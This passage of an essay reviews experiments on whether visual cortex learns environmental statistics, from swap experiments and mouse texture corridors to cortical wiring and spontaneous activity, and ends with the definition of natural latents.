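In a young animal, learning and development happen together and are hard to tell apart. An adult's cortex has finished most of its development, so if it comes to match new images within hours or weeks, evolution and retinal waves can't explain the match. Experiments on adults can also show whether learning requires a reward. If it does, what a circuit learns depends on what the animal wants as well as on what it sees.

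### Swapping objects during eye movements

Many neurons in the inferior temporal cortex respond more to one object than to another, wherever the objects appear on the retina. Neurons could learn this from eye movements. When a monkey looks towards an object at the edge of its view, the object's image jumps to the centre of the retina. The second image comes soon after the first, so a trace rule would link them.

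Li and DiCarlo (2008), in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, broke this regularity in macaques. An object appeared above or below the centre of a monkey's gaze, and the monkey moved its eyes to look at it. At one position, the experimenters swapped the object for a different one during the eye movement, while at the other they left it unchanged.

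Suppose a neuron prefers object P to object N, and every glance towards P at the swap position ends on N. A trace rule should then make the neuron's responses to the two objects more similar at that position. As predicted, the preference for P weakened there and sometimes reversed, according to Halvagal and Zenke's *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*. A later version of the experiment altered tolerance to size instead of position, and selectivity changed by about 25% per hour of exposure, according to Jia, Hong and DiCarlo's *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* (2021).

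Li and DiCarlo (2012), in *Neuronal Learning of Invariant Object Representation in the Ventral Visual Stream*, then varied the reward. Learning proceeded at the same rate regardless of the reward's size or whether it coincided with the images, even when the monkey's task didn't involve the objects. They concluded that the mechanism is fully unsupervised. *Mechanisms of object recognition*, a review of research on pigeons and primates, counters that this doesn't show that reward is unnecessary, and that the monkeys in the earlier experiments were rewarded for looking at the objects. The results do show that the timing of the images, not the reward, determined which objects the neurons confused.

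Jia and colleagues tested whether these changes could affect recognition. Earlier experiments on people had found only small effects, such as a 3% change in performance, which seemed hard to reconcile with the large changes in monkeys' neurons. Jia and colleagues showed people pairs of images in quick succession, one of a medium-sized face and one of a large face. People became worse at telling faces apart at the large size when the paired images had shown different faces, and better when both had shown the same face. Their performance barely changed for these faces at a smaller size or for faces they had not seen during the exposure.

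To connect the neurons to the behaviour, Jia and colleagues simulated a population of inferior temporal neurons with a simple rule. If image B follows image A, the neuron's response to A changes by

Δr(A) = α(r(B) − r(A))

Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second for P and 2 for N, at either size. With α = 0.1, showing large P before medium N lowers the response to large P from 10 to 9.2, and showing large N before medium P raises the response to large N from 2 to 2.8, so the neuron distinguishes the large objects less well. But if the neuron starts with a response of 5 to both large objects, normal pairings, in which each large object comes before the same object at medium size, change these responses to 5.5 for P and 4.7 for N. The same rule can therefore increase or reduce the neuron's tolerance to size, depending on which object follows which.

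Jia and colleagues set α from the monkey recordings, which gave a far smaller value than in this example, and did not adjust the model to fit the human results. The model predicted the direction, size and time course of the changes quite well, although it overestimated them after 1,600 exposures. With α four times larger or smaller, it no longer predicted the results well. The model assumes that the inferior temporal cortex works in nearly the same way in monkeys and people. Its rule describes how neurons' responses change, not how synapses change, and the underlying changes could be in earlier areas. Halvagal and Zenke's rule, which does act on synapses, reproduces the swap effect in a simulated network.

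### Textured corridors with and without water

The swap experiments followed neurons in one area, in monkeys that worked for rewards. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded from much of the visual cortex of adult mice and gave some of the mice no reward. The mice ran on a floating ball through virtual corridors 4 metres long, separated by 2 metres of grey. The walls showed sections of large photographs of natural textures, such as leaves or circles.

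One group of mice was thirsty and could get water in one of the two corridors, after a sound played at a random position. Within about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation only in the rewarded corridor. A second group, which was not thirsty, ran through the same corridors for a similar time and heard the same sounds but received no water. A control group saw striped gratings instead of the textures.

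Zhong and colleagues recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at once. For each neuron they calculated how strongly its activity differed between two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ½(σ₁ + σ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are its average activities in the two corridors and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. They counted a neuron as selective if d′ was at least 0.3 or at most −0.3. This is a low threshold. If activity follows a bell curve with the same spread in both corridors, a neuron at the threshold would identify the corridor from one sample of its activity only 56% of the time. The measure therefore shows how many neurons carry some information about the texture, not how many could identify it alone.

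After the two weeks, many more neurons were selective in a group of areas towards the middle of the brain, which Zhong and colleagues call the medial region. The number rose with reward (P = 0.007, four mice) and without it (P = 0.0003, nine mice), but not in the mice that had seen gratings (P = 0.32, three mice), so running in virtual reality was not enough to cause the change. The proportion of selective neurons in V1 hardly changed, with or without reward.

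Neurons could have learned positions along the corridor instead of textures. To check this, Zhong and colleagues introduced new corridors whose walls came from other parts of the same photographs. Neurons that fired in a particular order along the first leaf corridor did not keep that order in the second, so they weren't marking distance. The population's activity still distinguished leaves from circles, even in mice that had never seen either texture, so exposure had refined a distinction the cortex could already make.

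Reward did add a signal in the anterior visual areas. In rewarded mice, some neurons there became active in the rewarded corridor several seconds before the first lick and fell silent when the water arrived. In the second leaf corridor, which gave no water, these neurons were more active on trials when the mouse licked. Zhong and colleagues interpret this activity as a prediction of reward, and unrewarded mice did not show it. The paper describes the anterior areas as changing only with reward, although it also reports a change in selectivity there in unrewarded mice (P = 0.020, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

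Other experiments have found a larger role for reward. Henschke and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, showed mice the same grating repeatedly in a virtual corridor. The proportion of V1 neurons selective for the grating rose if the mice received rewards, even at random places, but not after five days of seeing the grating without reward. Zhong and colleagues suggest that differences in the tasks or in how responses were measured might explain why studies of V1 disagree.

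Counting selective neurons can also miss differences in how they work together. *How reward and experience shape neural population dynamics in mouse visual cortex* (2026) reanalysed recordings from three rewarded and three unrewarded mice in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, and broke the activity down into a few shared patterns. After learning, the two largest patterns accounted for 90.1% of the explained variance in the rewarded mice and 78.6% in the unrewarded mice. The largest patterns also distinguished the textures best in the rewarded mice, while in the unrewarded mice the information about texture was mostly in smaller patterns. A neuron that receives this activity and learns its principal components would therefore pick up the difference between the textures more easily in the rewarded mice. But the samples were tiny, and thirst, arousal or small movements before a reward could have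 contributed to the difference between the groups.

### Two leaf textures move apart

The result for the second leaf texture, leaf2, bears most on what kind of statistics the cortex learns. The rewarded mice at first licked in the leaf2 corridor as they did in the corridor with the first leaf texture, leaf1. After about a week of further training, they learned that leaf2 never gave water and stopped. The unrewarded mice had never received water in either corridor.

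Zhong and colleagues used the neurons most selective for leaf1 and for the circles to define an axis, with leaf1 at one end and the circles at the other. They then measured where leaf2 fell on it:

S = (d_circle − d_leaf) / (d_circle + d_leaf)

where d_circle is the distance along the axis from leaf2 to the circles and d_leaf is the distance from leaf2 to leaf1. For example, if the circles are at −1, leaf1 is at 1 and leaf2 is at 0.6, the distances are 1.6 and 0.4, and S is 0.6. If leaf2 is at 0, S is 0. Seen from the midpoint, the response to leaf2 is then at right angles, or orthogonal, to the axis.

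In mice new to the textures, neural responses to leaf2 were closer to those for leaf1 than to those for the circles. After exposure without reward, the leaf2 responses had moved towards the middle between the two in all four visual regions, most strongly in the medial one. Rewarded mice showed the same effect, although it was not statistically significant in V1 (P = 0.084). Control mice that had seen gratings showed no change. More neurons in the medial region also distinguished leaf1 from leaf2 after exposure, with or without reward.

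A weaker response to leaf2 would also move it towards the middle of the axis, so the index alone doesn't prove that the response rotated. The extra neurons that distinguished the two leaf textures make separation the more plausible explanation. If so, the cortex made its representations of the textures less similar than they had been, rather than simply copying the textures' similarity, even though nothing in the unrewarded mice's situation required them to tell the two apart.

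An example with two neurons is enough to show which rules could do this. Suppose the neurons' inputs are (2, 1) for leaf1 and (1, 2) for leaf2. The cosine similarity between these two input vectors is 0.80.

| Connections between the two neurons | Response to leaf1 | Response to leaf2 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| Excitation of strength 0.5 | (3.33, 2.67) | (2.67, 3.33) | 0.98 |
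| Inhibition of strength 0.5 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |

Both textures activate both neurons, so a Hebbian rule strengthens the excitation between the neurons and makes the responses to the two textures more alike. Anti-Hebbian inhibition removes correlations by growing until the neurons are no longer active together. Here that happens at a strength of 0.5, where the responses to the two textures are orthogonal. Neurons that follow the BCM rule could also separate the textures if each became selective for one of them.

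This seems to conflict with the swap experiments, where exposure made responses to different objects more alike. Timing may explain the difference. The swapped images followed each other almost immediately, whereas at least 3.3 seconds of grey separated any two corridors. Both results could come from a rule that makes responses to images more alike when the images appear close together in time and decorrelates them otherwise.

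Zhong and colleagues did not measure synapses, and they leave connecting their results to a plasticity rule for future work. The changes they found might not all be in the synapses. In a related study, Failor, Carandini and Harris measured the tuning of populations of 4,000 V1 neurons before and after mice learned a visual task, as described in an early version titled *Visuomotor association orthogonalizes visual cortical population codes*. The published version, *Visual experience orthogonalizes visual cortical stimulus responses via population code transformation*, reports that responses to the task's stimuli became more orthogonal, by an amount that varied from trial to trial. This variation suggested to them a dynamic process in the circuit rather than a fixed change in synaptic strength. They also found that an ideal decoder could already distinguish the stimuli perfectly before training,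 so more orthogonal responses would help only a more limited decoder, as other brain areas may be.

### Faster learning after exposure

If exposure builds useful representations, it should help an animal that later has to use them. Zhong and colleagues tested this in 23 more mice. Eleven ran through textured corridors without reward for 10 days, seven ran through corridors with gratings, and five had no experience of virtual corridors. All of them then spent five days learning which of two textured corridors gave water. The water came automatically on the first day, and after that the mice had to lick for it.

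All three groups discriminated well by the end, but the mice that already knew the textures generally learned faster. The table gives P values for the differences in performance between groups on each day.

| Comparison | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures against no exposure | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.055 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Textures against gratings | 0.54 | 0.035 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
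| Gratings against no exposure | 0.008 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The comparison with gratings matters most because both groups had practised running in virtual corridors. The advantage was significant on one day out of five, without correction for multiple tests. The usual correction would require a P value below 0.01. Some of the advantage over untrained mice may come from familiarity with virtual reality, since the mice that had seen gratings also did better than untrained mice on the first day. The experiment supports the idea that exposure to particular textures speeds up learning about them, but a larger experiment is needed to establish this.

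Learning a task may also change the cortex in ways that exposure does not. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (2026) compared monkeys trained to discriminate objects with monkeys that had not learned the task. The trained monkeys' neurons were more selective for objects, and artificial networks trained on the task with gradient-based learning reproduced the differences well. This doesn't show that the brain uses backpropagation, and finding out how much exposure contributes would require a group of monkeys that saw the same objects without a task.

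### Tuning that keeps drifting

Neurons' tuning also changes when the environment stays the same, which researchers call representational drift. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (Bauer, Lewin and colleagues, 2024) followed individual V1 neurons in six adult mice for a month. The neurons' preferred orientations correlated at 0.97 between consecutive days and at 0.80 over 20 days. The median drift was only about 0.3° per day, and differences in running were too small to explain it.

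The researchers then fitted mice with goggles whose cylindrical lenses let them see only one orientation. Over four weeks, neurons' preferences moved towards that orientation. Neurons that preferred other orientations might have drifted further than usual, or all neurons might have drifted as far as before but more often towards the visible orientation. Randomly shuffling the drift distances among neurons in the data made little difference to the overall shift, while shuffling the directions eliminated it, so experience had changed the direction of drift and not its size.

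Bauer and colleagues followed the same neurons throughout and saw them change their preferred orientation, which is clearer evidence of instruction than the experiments with striped cylinders gave. Their analysis left out neurons that gained or lost orientation tuning during the experiment, so neurons falling silent can't explain the shift. Three weeks after the goggles came off, the original distribution of preferences had largely returned.

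Bauer and colleagues reproduced the drift in a model with two causes of synaptic change:

Δw = ρ(w)(kH + ξ)

H is the Hebbian product of the two neurons' activities, k sets its strength, and ξ is a random change that occurs regardless of what the animal sees. The factor ρ(w) makes strong synapses change more than weak ones. Under normal vision, the Hebbian part counteracts the random changes. With goggles, it shifts the neurons' tuning towards the remaining orientation. The experiment did not measure either part at a synapse.

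Learning can keep a weight near the value set by the input, even though the weight never stops changing. Suppose a weight receives a random change with a standard deviation of 0.05 each day. Without correction, its typical error after 100 days is 0.5 and still growing. If learning removes 10% of the error each day, the typical error levels off at about 0.11.

Premise 1 refers to the weights that a learning rule settles on. If weights keep changing at random, they never settle, but vary around the state that recent experience favours. The learning rule may also leave some changes uncorrected. In Oja's subspace network, for example, the input determines the plane that two neurons represent but not their directions within it. Random changes could slowly rotate both neurons in that plane without any loss of information. Similarly, V1 neurons could exchange preferred orientations over months while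 the population continued to represent all of them. The environment would then determine a property of the population, and a single neuron's tuning on one day would be weak evidence of that property.

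## Whether wiring and spontaneous activity mirror the environment

Nellessen and Kirchner's formula for a layer, W = C/ρ, predicts that the strength of the connection between two neurons in the same layer is proportional to the covariance of their activity. Researchers can test this directly. If the senses dominate the neurons' activity, the wiring should reflect which things occur together in the environment. The wiring also influences cortical activity when nothing is in view, so spontaneous activity might reflect the same patterns.

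### Which neighbours connect

In *Functional specificity of local synaptic connections in neocortical networks*, Ko, Hofer and colleagues (2011) recorded the visual responses of neurons in layers 2 and 3 of V1 in anaesthetised mice between 22 and 26 days old. They then cut slices from the same brains, found the same neurons again and made each one fire while recording from up to three of its neighbours. They found 43 of the 222 possible connections they tested (19%). The connection rate depended on how similarly the two neurons responded.

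| Pairs of neurons | Connections found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred orientations less than 22.5° apart | 10 of 26 | 38% |
| Preferred orientations more than 67.5° apart | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Responses to natural films correlated above 0.15 | 13 of 26 | 50% |
| Responses to natural films correlated below 0.05 | 5 of 44 | 11% |

Neurons that respond similarly tend to connect, a pattern called like-to-like connectivity. Responses to natural films predicted connections better than responses to gratings did, which makes sense if the wiring reflects ordinary vision. The rule W = C/ρ predicts no connections between uncorrelated neurons, but 11% of such pairs were connected. Neurons that preferred the same orientation also connected whether or not they preferred the same direction of motion.

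The formula covers both the existence and the strength of connections. Ko and colleagues found no significant relation between the strength of a connection and the similarity of the neurons' responses, though they had few connections to compare. With more data, some of the same researchers reported in *Functional organization of excitatory synaptic strength in primary visual cortex* (Cossell, Iacaruso and colleagues, 2015) that strengths vary over two orders of magnitude and that very few connections are strong. Those few mostly linked the neurons with the most similar responses.

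How much this preference matters to the circuit depends on whether one counts connections or adds up their strengths. *Specific excitatory connectivity for feature integration in mouse primary visual cortex* fitted a model to the connection rates for orientation and described the preference as fairly weak. In one version of the model, 68% of the recurrent synapses were random. A simple like-to-like rule had an appreciable effect on the network only when the specificity parameter was 0.8, well above the fitted value of 0.45. If the strongest synapses are also the most selective, connection rates alone understate the effect.

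Connections could also be the cause of the similarity, because neurons that excite each other will respond more alike. A 2013 follow-up by the same group found that the similarity came first, which makes this an unlikely explanation for most of the like-to-like pattern. In mice whose eyes had only just opened, neurons were already selective for visual features, but those with similar responses were no more likely than others to connect. The preference appeared over the following days, as connections formed between similar neurons and disappeared between unresponsive ones.

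A 2014 experiment showed that mice can develop much of this pattern without seeing anything, although the timing suggests that they learn it by seeing. Mice raised in the dark also developed more connections between neurons with similar responses. The relation to natural films was weaker than in normal mice, and connections between unresponsive neurons did not disappear as they usually do. Vision therefore refined the wiring but wasn't necessary for its basic pattern. A Hebbian rule could still be responsible, since neurons that share inputs are active together in the dark too, but the brain's own activity would then have driven the learning.

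### Edges along a contour

Two neurons can prefer the same orientation but respond to different parts of the scene. Their tendency to fire together then depends on where their receptive fields lie. If both prefer horizontal edges, one long horizontal edge can activate both when their receptive fields are side by side, but not when one is above the other.

In 2017 Florencia Iacaruso, Ioana Gasler and Sonja Hofer tested whether connections in mouse V1 follow this geometry. They imaged single dendritic spines, the protrusions that receive most excitatory synapses, to find what each spine's input responded to. Inputs that responded to places outside the neuron's own receptive field were more common, and more likely to share its preferred orientation, when those places lay along the line of that orientation.

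Natural images contain the same regularity. *Emergence of local and global synaptic organization on cortical dendrites* points out that edges with the same orientation are overrepresented along a common axis, and that wiring of this kind could help detect long edges. Images also contain many curved contours, whose edges tend to lie on a common circle. If one edge is horizontal and the line to the next edge rises at an angle φ, the next edge should be tilted by 2φ to continue the circle. For example, an edge 20° off the axis should be tilted by 40°.

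The simulation in *Emergence of local and global synaptic organization on cortical dendrites* matches recordings from mice better for straight contours than for curved ones. In the simulation, synapses away from the neuron's axis often preferred an orientation at right angles to the neuron's own. This is consistent with the statistics of curved contours, but such synapses were less common in the recordings.

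As in the network built from principal components, edge detectors respond nonlinearly, so a pairwise rule between them could store higher-order structure in the image. The mouse data don't show whether each animal learned the match from its own surroundings, though, because the match could also have evolved in response to the same contours.

### A wiring map from one mouse

The experiments on slices covered neurons a few hundredths of a millimetre apart. The MICrONS project made a much larger map by recording from a mouse's visual cortex and then imaging about a cubic millimetre of it with an electron microscope. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used this map to compare neurons' connections with their responses. It analysed 148 neurons whose axons people had checked by hand and 4,811 neurons that received synapses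 from them, all from one animal.

To compare responses, the researchers trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's activity, then showed the network 250 ten-second film clips. Experiments in other mice confirmed that correlations between the network's predictions were close to those between real responses.

Axons can only form synapses on dendrites they come near, so neurons with similar responses might connect often just because they lie close together. Ding and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's partners with two groups of neurons it did not connect to. Those in the nearby group had a dendrite within 5 micrometres of the neuron's axon, and those in the distant group were in the same area but had no dendrite that close.

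The neuron's partners responded most similarly to it, followed by the nearby group and then the distant group. This held within V1, within the higher visual areas, and for connections in both directions between them. Similarity therefore predicted both where an axon ran and which dendrites along its path it connected to. Axons formed synapses at only a minority of the places where they could have. In V1 there was on average about one synapse for each millimetre of dendrite within reach of an axon.

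The model also separated what a neuron responds to from where its receptive field is. A neuron's axon tended to run near the dendrites of neurons that matched it on both. But among the dendrites within reach, only a match in what the neurons respond to made a synapse more likely. Having receptive fields close together made no difference in most cases, and in V1 made a synapse slightly less likely.

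This is hard to reconcile with the idea that wiring simply copies the correlations in its input. Neurons with nearby receptive fields usually receive correlated input, so location ought to affect synapses too. The paths of axons do reflect location, which Ding and colleagues say could result from chemical guidance during development, the survival of axons in areas with similar responses, or both. If guidance sets the paths, Hebbian learning can only select among the dendrites that development has put within an axon's reach.

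Some of the effects were also very small. Larger synapses are usually stronger, and synapse size correlated with the similarity of the two neurons at r = 0.032. This was statistically significant across 6,608 connected pairs, but similarity accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in size. Within layers 2 and 3 of V1, connected neurons preferred similar orientations, but so did nearby unconnected neurons. The researchers think this part of the mouse's V1 happened to favour certain orientations. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later reanalysed 706 connected pairs in V1 from the same data and found that a broader comparison of the neurons' responses still predicted connections after controlling for proximity.

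Pairwise similarity didn't fully explain the wiring. Neurons that received synapses from the same cell resembled one another more than would be expected from their similarity to that cell alone. A table of pairwise correlations between neurons and their targets wouldn't show this grouping.

Like a receptive field, a pattern of connections is weak evidence about the rule that produced it. Ding and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network of 1,000 units to classify images by gradient descent, which isn't Hebbian. The network developed like-to-like connections about as strong as the mouse's, and removing them harmed its performance more than removing random connections with the same weights. *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* describes a network trained to predict its next visual input. Its excitatory units also connected like to like,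 and, as in the mouse, direction-selective units connected most often if they preferred the same or opposite directions.

### Cats whose eyes did not align

An experiment that alters correlations can show whether they affect the wiring. In 1992 Siegrid Löwel and Wolf Singer reported such an experiment on cats with strabismus, or misaligned eyes, caused by surgery when they were kittens. Both eyes still received detailed images, but matching points in the two retinas no longer received light from the same part of the scene at the same time.

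The researchers later traced long-range horizontal connections, which link groups of neurons in V1 that may be several millimetres apart. Most neurons in these cats responded to only one eye. The connections mostly linked groups that responded to the same eye, which they don't do in cats with normal vision.

Suppose that with aligned eyes, two distant groups driven mainly by the left eye have a covariance of 0.6, and a left-eye group and a right-eye group have a covariance of 0.5. Misaligning the eyes leaves the same-eye covariance unchanged but reduces the opposite-eye covariance to about 0. W = C/ρ then predicts that connections between opposite-eye groups will fall from 83% of the strength of same-eye connections to almost nothing.

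This is stronger evidence than like-to-like connectivity in a normal animal, because the cats couldn't have evolved connections suited to their surgery. Loss of activity can't easily explain the result either, since both eyes were open and active. The correlation between the two eyes' activity had changed, and the connections changed in the direction a Hebbian rule predicts, so the experience was instructive.

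But misaligning the eyes changed both the correlation between their inputs and which eye the neurons responded to, so the result doesn't separate the effect of correlated input from that of similar responses. Synapses earlier in the pathway could have changed first, and the horizontal connections could then have followed the neurons' new responses. This order would be natural under a local learning rule, because the images on the retinas can affect a horizontal synapse only through the responses of the two neurons it joins. Those responses also depend on inherited wiring and on what the neurons have already learned. So the horizontal wiring reflects both correlated input and similar responses, but similar responses influence it more directly.

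### Inhibition between similar neurons

These results all concern excitatory connections. If those connections acted alone, neurons with similar responses would amplify one another, as Nellessen and Kirchner conclude. But the cortex also has inhibitory neurons, and some of them also follow a like-to-like rule.

*Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex* (Znamenskiy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examines parvalbumin-expressing cells, a common type of inhibitory neuron in mouse V1. These cells connect to most of their neighbours, but each one most strongly inhibits the excitatory neurons that strongly excite it and share its visual preferences. Studies that test only whether a connection exists can miss this, which may be why the predictive network's designers describe inhibition in V1 as only weakly matched to the neurons it affects.

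Whether a circuit amplifies or suppresses a shared signal depends on the balance. If like-to-like excitation feeds a pattern of activity back to itself with strength a, and inhibition opposes it with strength b, a linear model multiplies the pattern by

1/(1 − a + b)

If a and b are both 0.5, the inhibition cancels the excitation. If b rises to 0.7, the activity falls to 83% of what the input alone would produce.

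In 2019 Selmaan Chettih and Christopher Harvey measured the balance in awake mice. They used light to make a single excitatory neuron in V1 fire while the mouse viewed visual stimuli, and recorded the neurons around it. On average, this made the surrounding neurons less active, and it suppressed neurons with similar tuning more than neurons with different tuning. Direct excitatory connections favour neurons with similar tuning, so the extra spikes must have recruited enough inhibition to more than offset that excitation.

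This resembles the anti-Hebbian layer described earlier, which learns correlations in order to remove them. The excitatory wiring of V1 roughly reflects which neurons respond together, but the circuit doesn't simply amplify what they have in common. The balance could differ when many neurons are active at once, since Chettih and Harvey stimulated only one at a time.

### Activity in the dark as a model of the world

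Spontaneous activity in the adult visual cortex can closely resemble activity during vision. *How do spontaneous and sensory-evoked activities interact?* reviews experiments in anaesthetised cats in which spontaneous patterns closely matched the cortex's response to a stimulus of a particular orientation.

One explanation, from Bayesian statistics, is that the cortex has a model of what might be in view, with a prior probability for each possibility, and that its activity consists of samples from that model. When an image arrives, the samples would reflect both the image and the prior. In complete darkness there is no visual evidence, so they would reflect only the prior, as *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* explains. If the model is accurate, the distribution of activity averaged over many natural images should match the distribution in the dark.

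Suppose 70% of outlines in the mist are trees and the rest are lamp posts. A tree looks broad 80% of the time and a lamp post looks broad 20% of the time. An observer with the correct prior gives a broad outline a 90% chance of being a tree and a narrow one a 37% chance. Since 62% of outlines are broad, these chances average 70%, the same as the prior. An observer with a prior of 50% would instead give chances of 80% and 20%, which average 57% across the same outlines. The average equals the prior only if the observer's model fits the world.

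Berkes, Orbán and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model*, tested this prediction in awake ferrets of different ages. A summary of the work, *Evidence of statistically optimal inference and learning in the visual cortex*, describes recordings from 14 ferrets between 29 and 151 days old. The researchers placed 16 electrodes in V1 and noted which of them detected spikes in each period of 2 milliseconds, which gives 65,536 possible patterns. They did this while the animals watched a film and again in complete darkness, then measured how different the two sets of patterns were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

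D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/Q(x)]

Here P(x) is how often pattern x occurs in one condition and Q(x) is how often it occurs in the other. The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to record the patterns in P with a code designed for Q, and it is zero if the frequencies are identical. In mature ferrets, the code designed for Q needed less than 1.5% more bits than the best possible code.

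The divergence between activity during natural films and activity in the dark fell as the ferrets grew up. This might happen if the cortex simply became more orderly with age, so Berkes and colleagues also showed the animals drifting gratings and noise made of random blocks. In the oldest age group, but not in the younger ones, activity in the dark was significantly closer to the responses to natural films than to the responses to these artificial stimuli.

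### Shared firing rates and random networks

Michael Okun, Kenneth Harris and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the match could come from the population rate, the number of neurons active at a given moment. Cortical neurons often become active or quiet together, whatever the animal is looking at. To test this, Okun and colleagues made surrogate data that preserved each neuron's average rate and the distribution of the population rate but were otherwise as random as possible. In recordings from the auditory cortex of rats and the visual cortex of cats, the divergence between two surrogate data sets was close to that between the real ones.

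Fiser, Lengyel and colleagues (2013) replied for the ferret group in *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations*, arguing that comparing one surrogate with another is the wrong test. Suppose four neurons are silent half the time during a film. Neurons 1 and 2 fire together for a quarter of the time, and neurons 3 and 4 fire together for the remaining quarter. The surrogate is also silent half the time, but each of the six possible pairs fires equally often in the other half.

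| Activity in the dark | Real film data against real dark data | Surrogate against surrogate | Real film data against surrogate dark data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pairs fire | 0 | 0 | 0.79 bits |
| Neurons 1 and 3 or 2 and 4 fire | Infinite | 0 | 0.79 bits |

The surrogates match in both rows, even though the real patterns in the second row share only silence. The last column is more informative when the real data match, because it shows that replacing the dark data with a surrogate would destroy the match. The particular pairings must therefore contribute to it.

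Fiser and colleagues made this comparison with the ferret data and found that the divergence did not fall significantly with age. In adults it was about 200, compared with about 100 between the real data sets. In a response, Okun, Yger and Harris (2013) accepted that the population rate didn't fully explain the ferrets' match, but maintained that their own observation was informative because the surrogates had tracked the real data even when the conditions differed a lot.

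Their other objection is harder to answer. They had simulated a network with random connections and no learning, and its spontaneous activity resembled its response to input. The divergence was 45 bits per second with the real data and 74 with the surrogate, so this network also passed the test that Fiser and colleagues recommended. The activity matched because the network had the same connections in both conditions. Fiser and colleagues replied that a random network would also have to match natural films better than gratings and block noise, which nobody had shown it could do. That is a fair reply about adaptation to natural scenes, but the adaptation need not come from learning. Fiser and colleagues agreed, and pointed out that their original paper had claimed only adaptation.

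To test whether vision was necessary, the ferret group recorded from animals whose eyelids had stayed closed until the experiment. Activity during the film and activity in the dark also grew more alike with age in these ferrets, although some difference remained in adults. Okun and colleagues took the growing similarity as direct evidence that development without learning is a major factor. Fiser and colleagues emphasised the remaining difference, which indicated that visual experience had contributed in the oldest group. They also noted that closed eyelids let through some blurred light, from which the animals could have learned. Both interpretations allow for a large contribution from development.

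Other observations fit this. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* reports that patterns of spontaneous activity in ferrets before eye opening partly predict the adult map of preferred orientations. In mice, *Uncorrelated Neural Firing in Mouse Visual Cortex during Spontaneous Retinal Waves* reports that neurons within a small column of cortex interacted in an adult-like way either before or immediately after the eyes opened.

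The trend with age isn't universal either. In 2021 Lilach Avitan, Geoffrey Goodhill and colleagues studied the tectum, the main visual centre of the fish brain, in zebrafish larvae from 4 to 15 days old. With age, the groups of neurons that fired together spontaneously became less similar to those that fired together in response to stimuli. This counts against the idea that every visual system comes to use its spontaneous activity as a prior, but it doesn't refute the ferret result, because a fish tectum is not a mammalian cortex.

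Models show that learning could produce such a match. *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity* (Asabuki and Clopath, 2025) proposed a pair of biologically plausible rules, for excitatory and inhibitory synapses, that make a network's spontaneous activity follow the statistics of its past input. In *Predictive learning rules generate a cortical-like replay of probabilistic sensory experiences*, each neuron reduces the mismatch between stimulus-evoked activity and the activity the network generates internally. The network then replays past stimuli about as often as it experienced them. Both models learn by prediction, so a match between spontaneous and evoked activity wouldn't be specific evidence for a correlation-driven rule.

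In 2008, Feng Han, Natalia Caporale and Yang Dan provided the most direct evidence that experience can shape spontaneous activity. They showed anaesthetised rats the same visual stimulus many times, and afterwards spontaneous waves in the visual cortex resembled the response to that stimulus more often than before. The effect was specific to the repeated stimulus, so experience influenced the pattern of the activity and not just its amount, but it lasted only minutes. To test whether development works the same way, researchers could raise ferrets with artificial scenes and see whether activity in the dark comes to match those scenes better than natural ones.

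## Whether the learned features are natural abstractions

Neurons in V1 respond to edges, but premise 4 requires brains to learn summaries that carry information about distant parts of the world and match human concepts. None of the experiments described so far directly tested whether brains learn such summaries. Alignment researchers have since defined the idea precisely enough to check whether a learned feature fits it.

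### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a natural latent by two conditions. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be observable parts of a system and Λ a latent variable.

Mediation means that the parts are independent of one another once we know Λ:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from any single part, so Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every i. In real systems this usually holds only approximately, and the definition then requires the remaining uncertainty about Λ, H(Λ | Xᵢ), to be at most a small number of bits ε.

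The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately satisfies both conditions. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in well-separated chunks are almost independent. A complete list of the molecules in one chunk would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because we couldn't reconstruct the list from another chunk. The colour of a bicycle frame roughly satisfies redundancy but not mediation. Any patch of a photograph of the frame reveals the colour, but the patches may also share other properties, such as the lighting.

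The main theorem is about two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation, but the two latents may be quite different. If Alice's latent also satisfies redundancy, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, because otherwise X₁ and X₂ would not be independent given that latent. Alice can work out her latent from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of this shared information, and Bob's latent determines it.

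Conversely, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's only if X₁ and X₂ each determine hers, because Bob could use either one as his latent and trivially satisfy mediation. If both learners use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so Alice and Bob can translate in both directions.

The theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The majority result in one batch is nearly always the majority result in the other, and the uncertainty that remains is 0.058 bits on average. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

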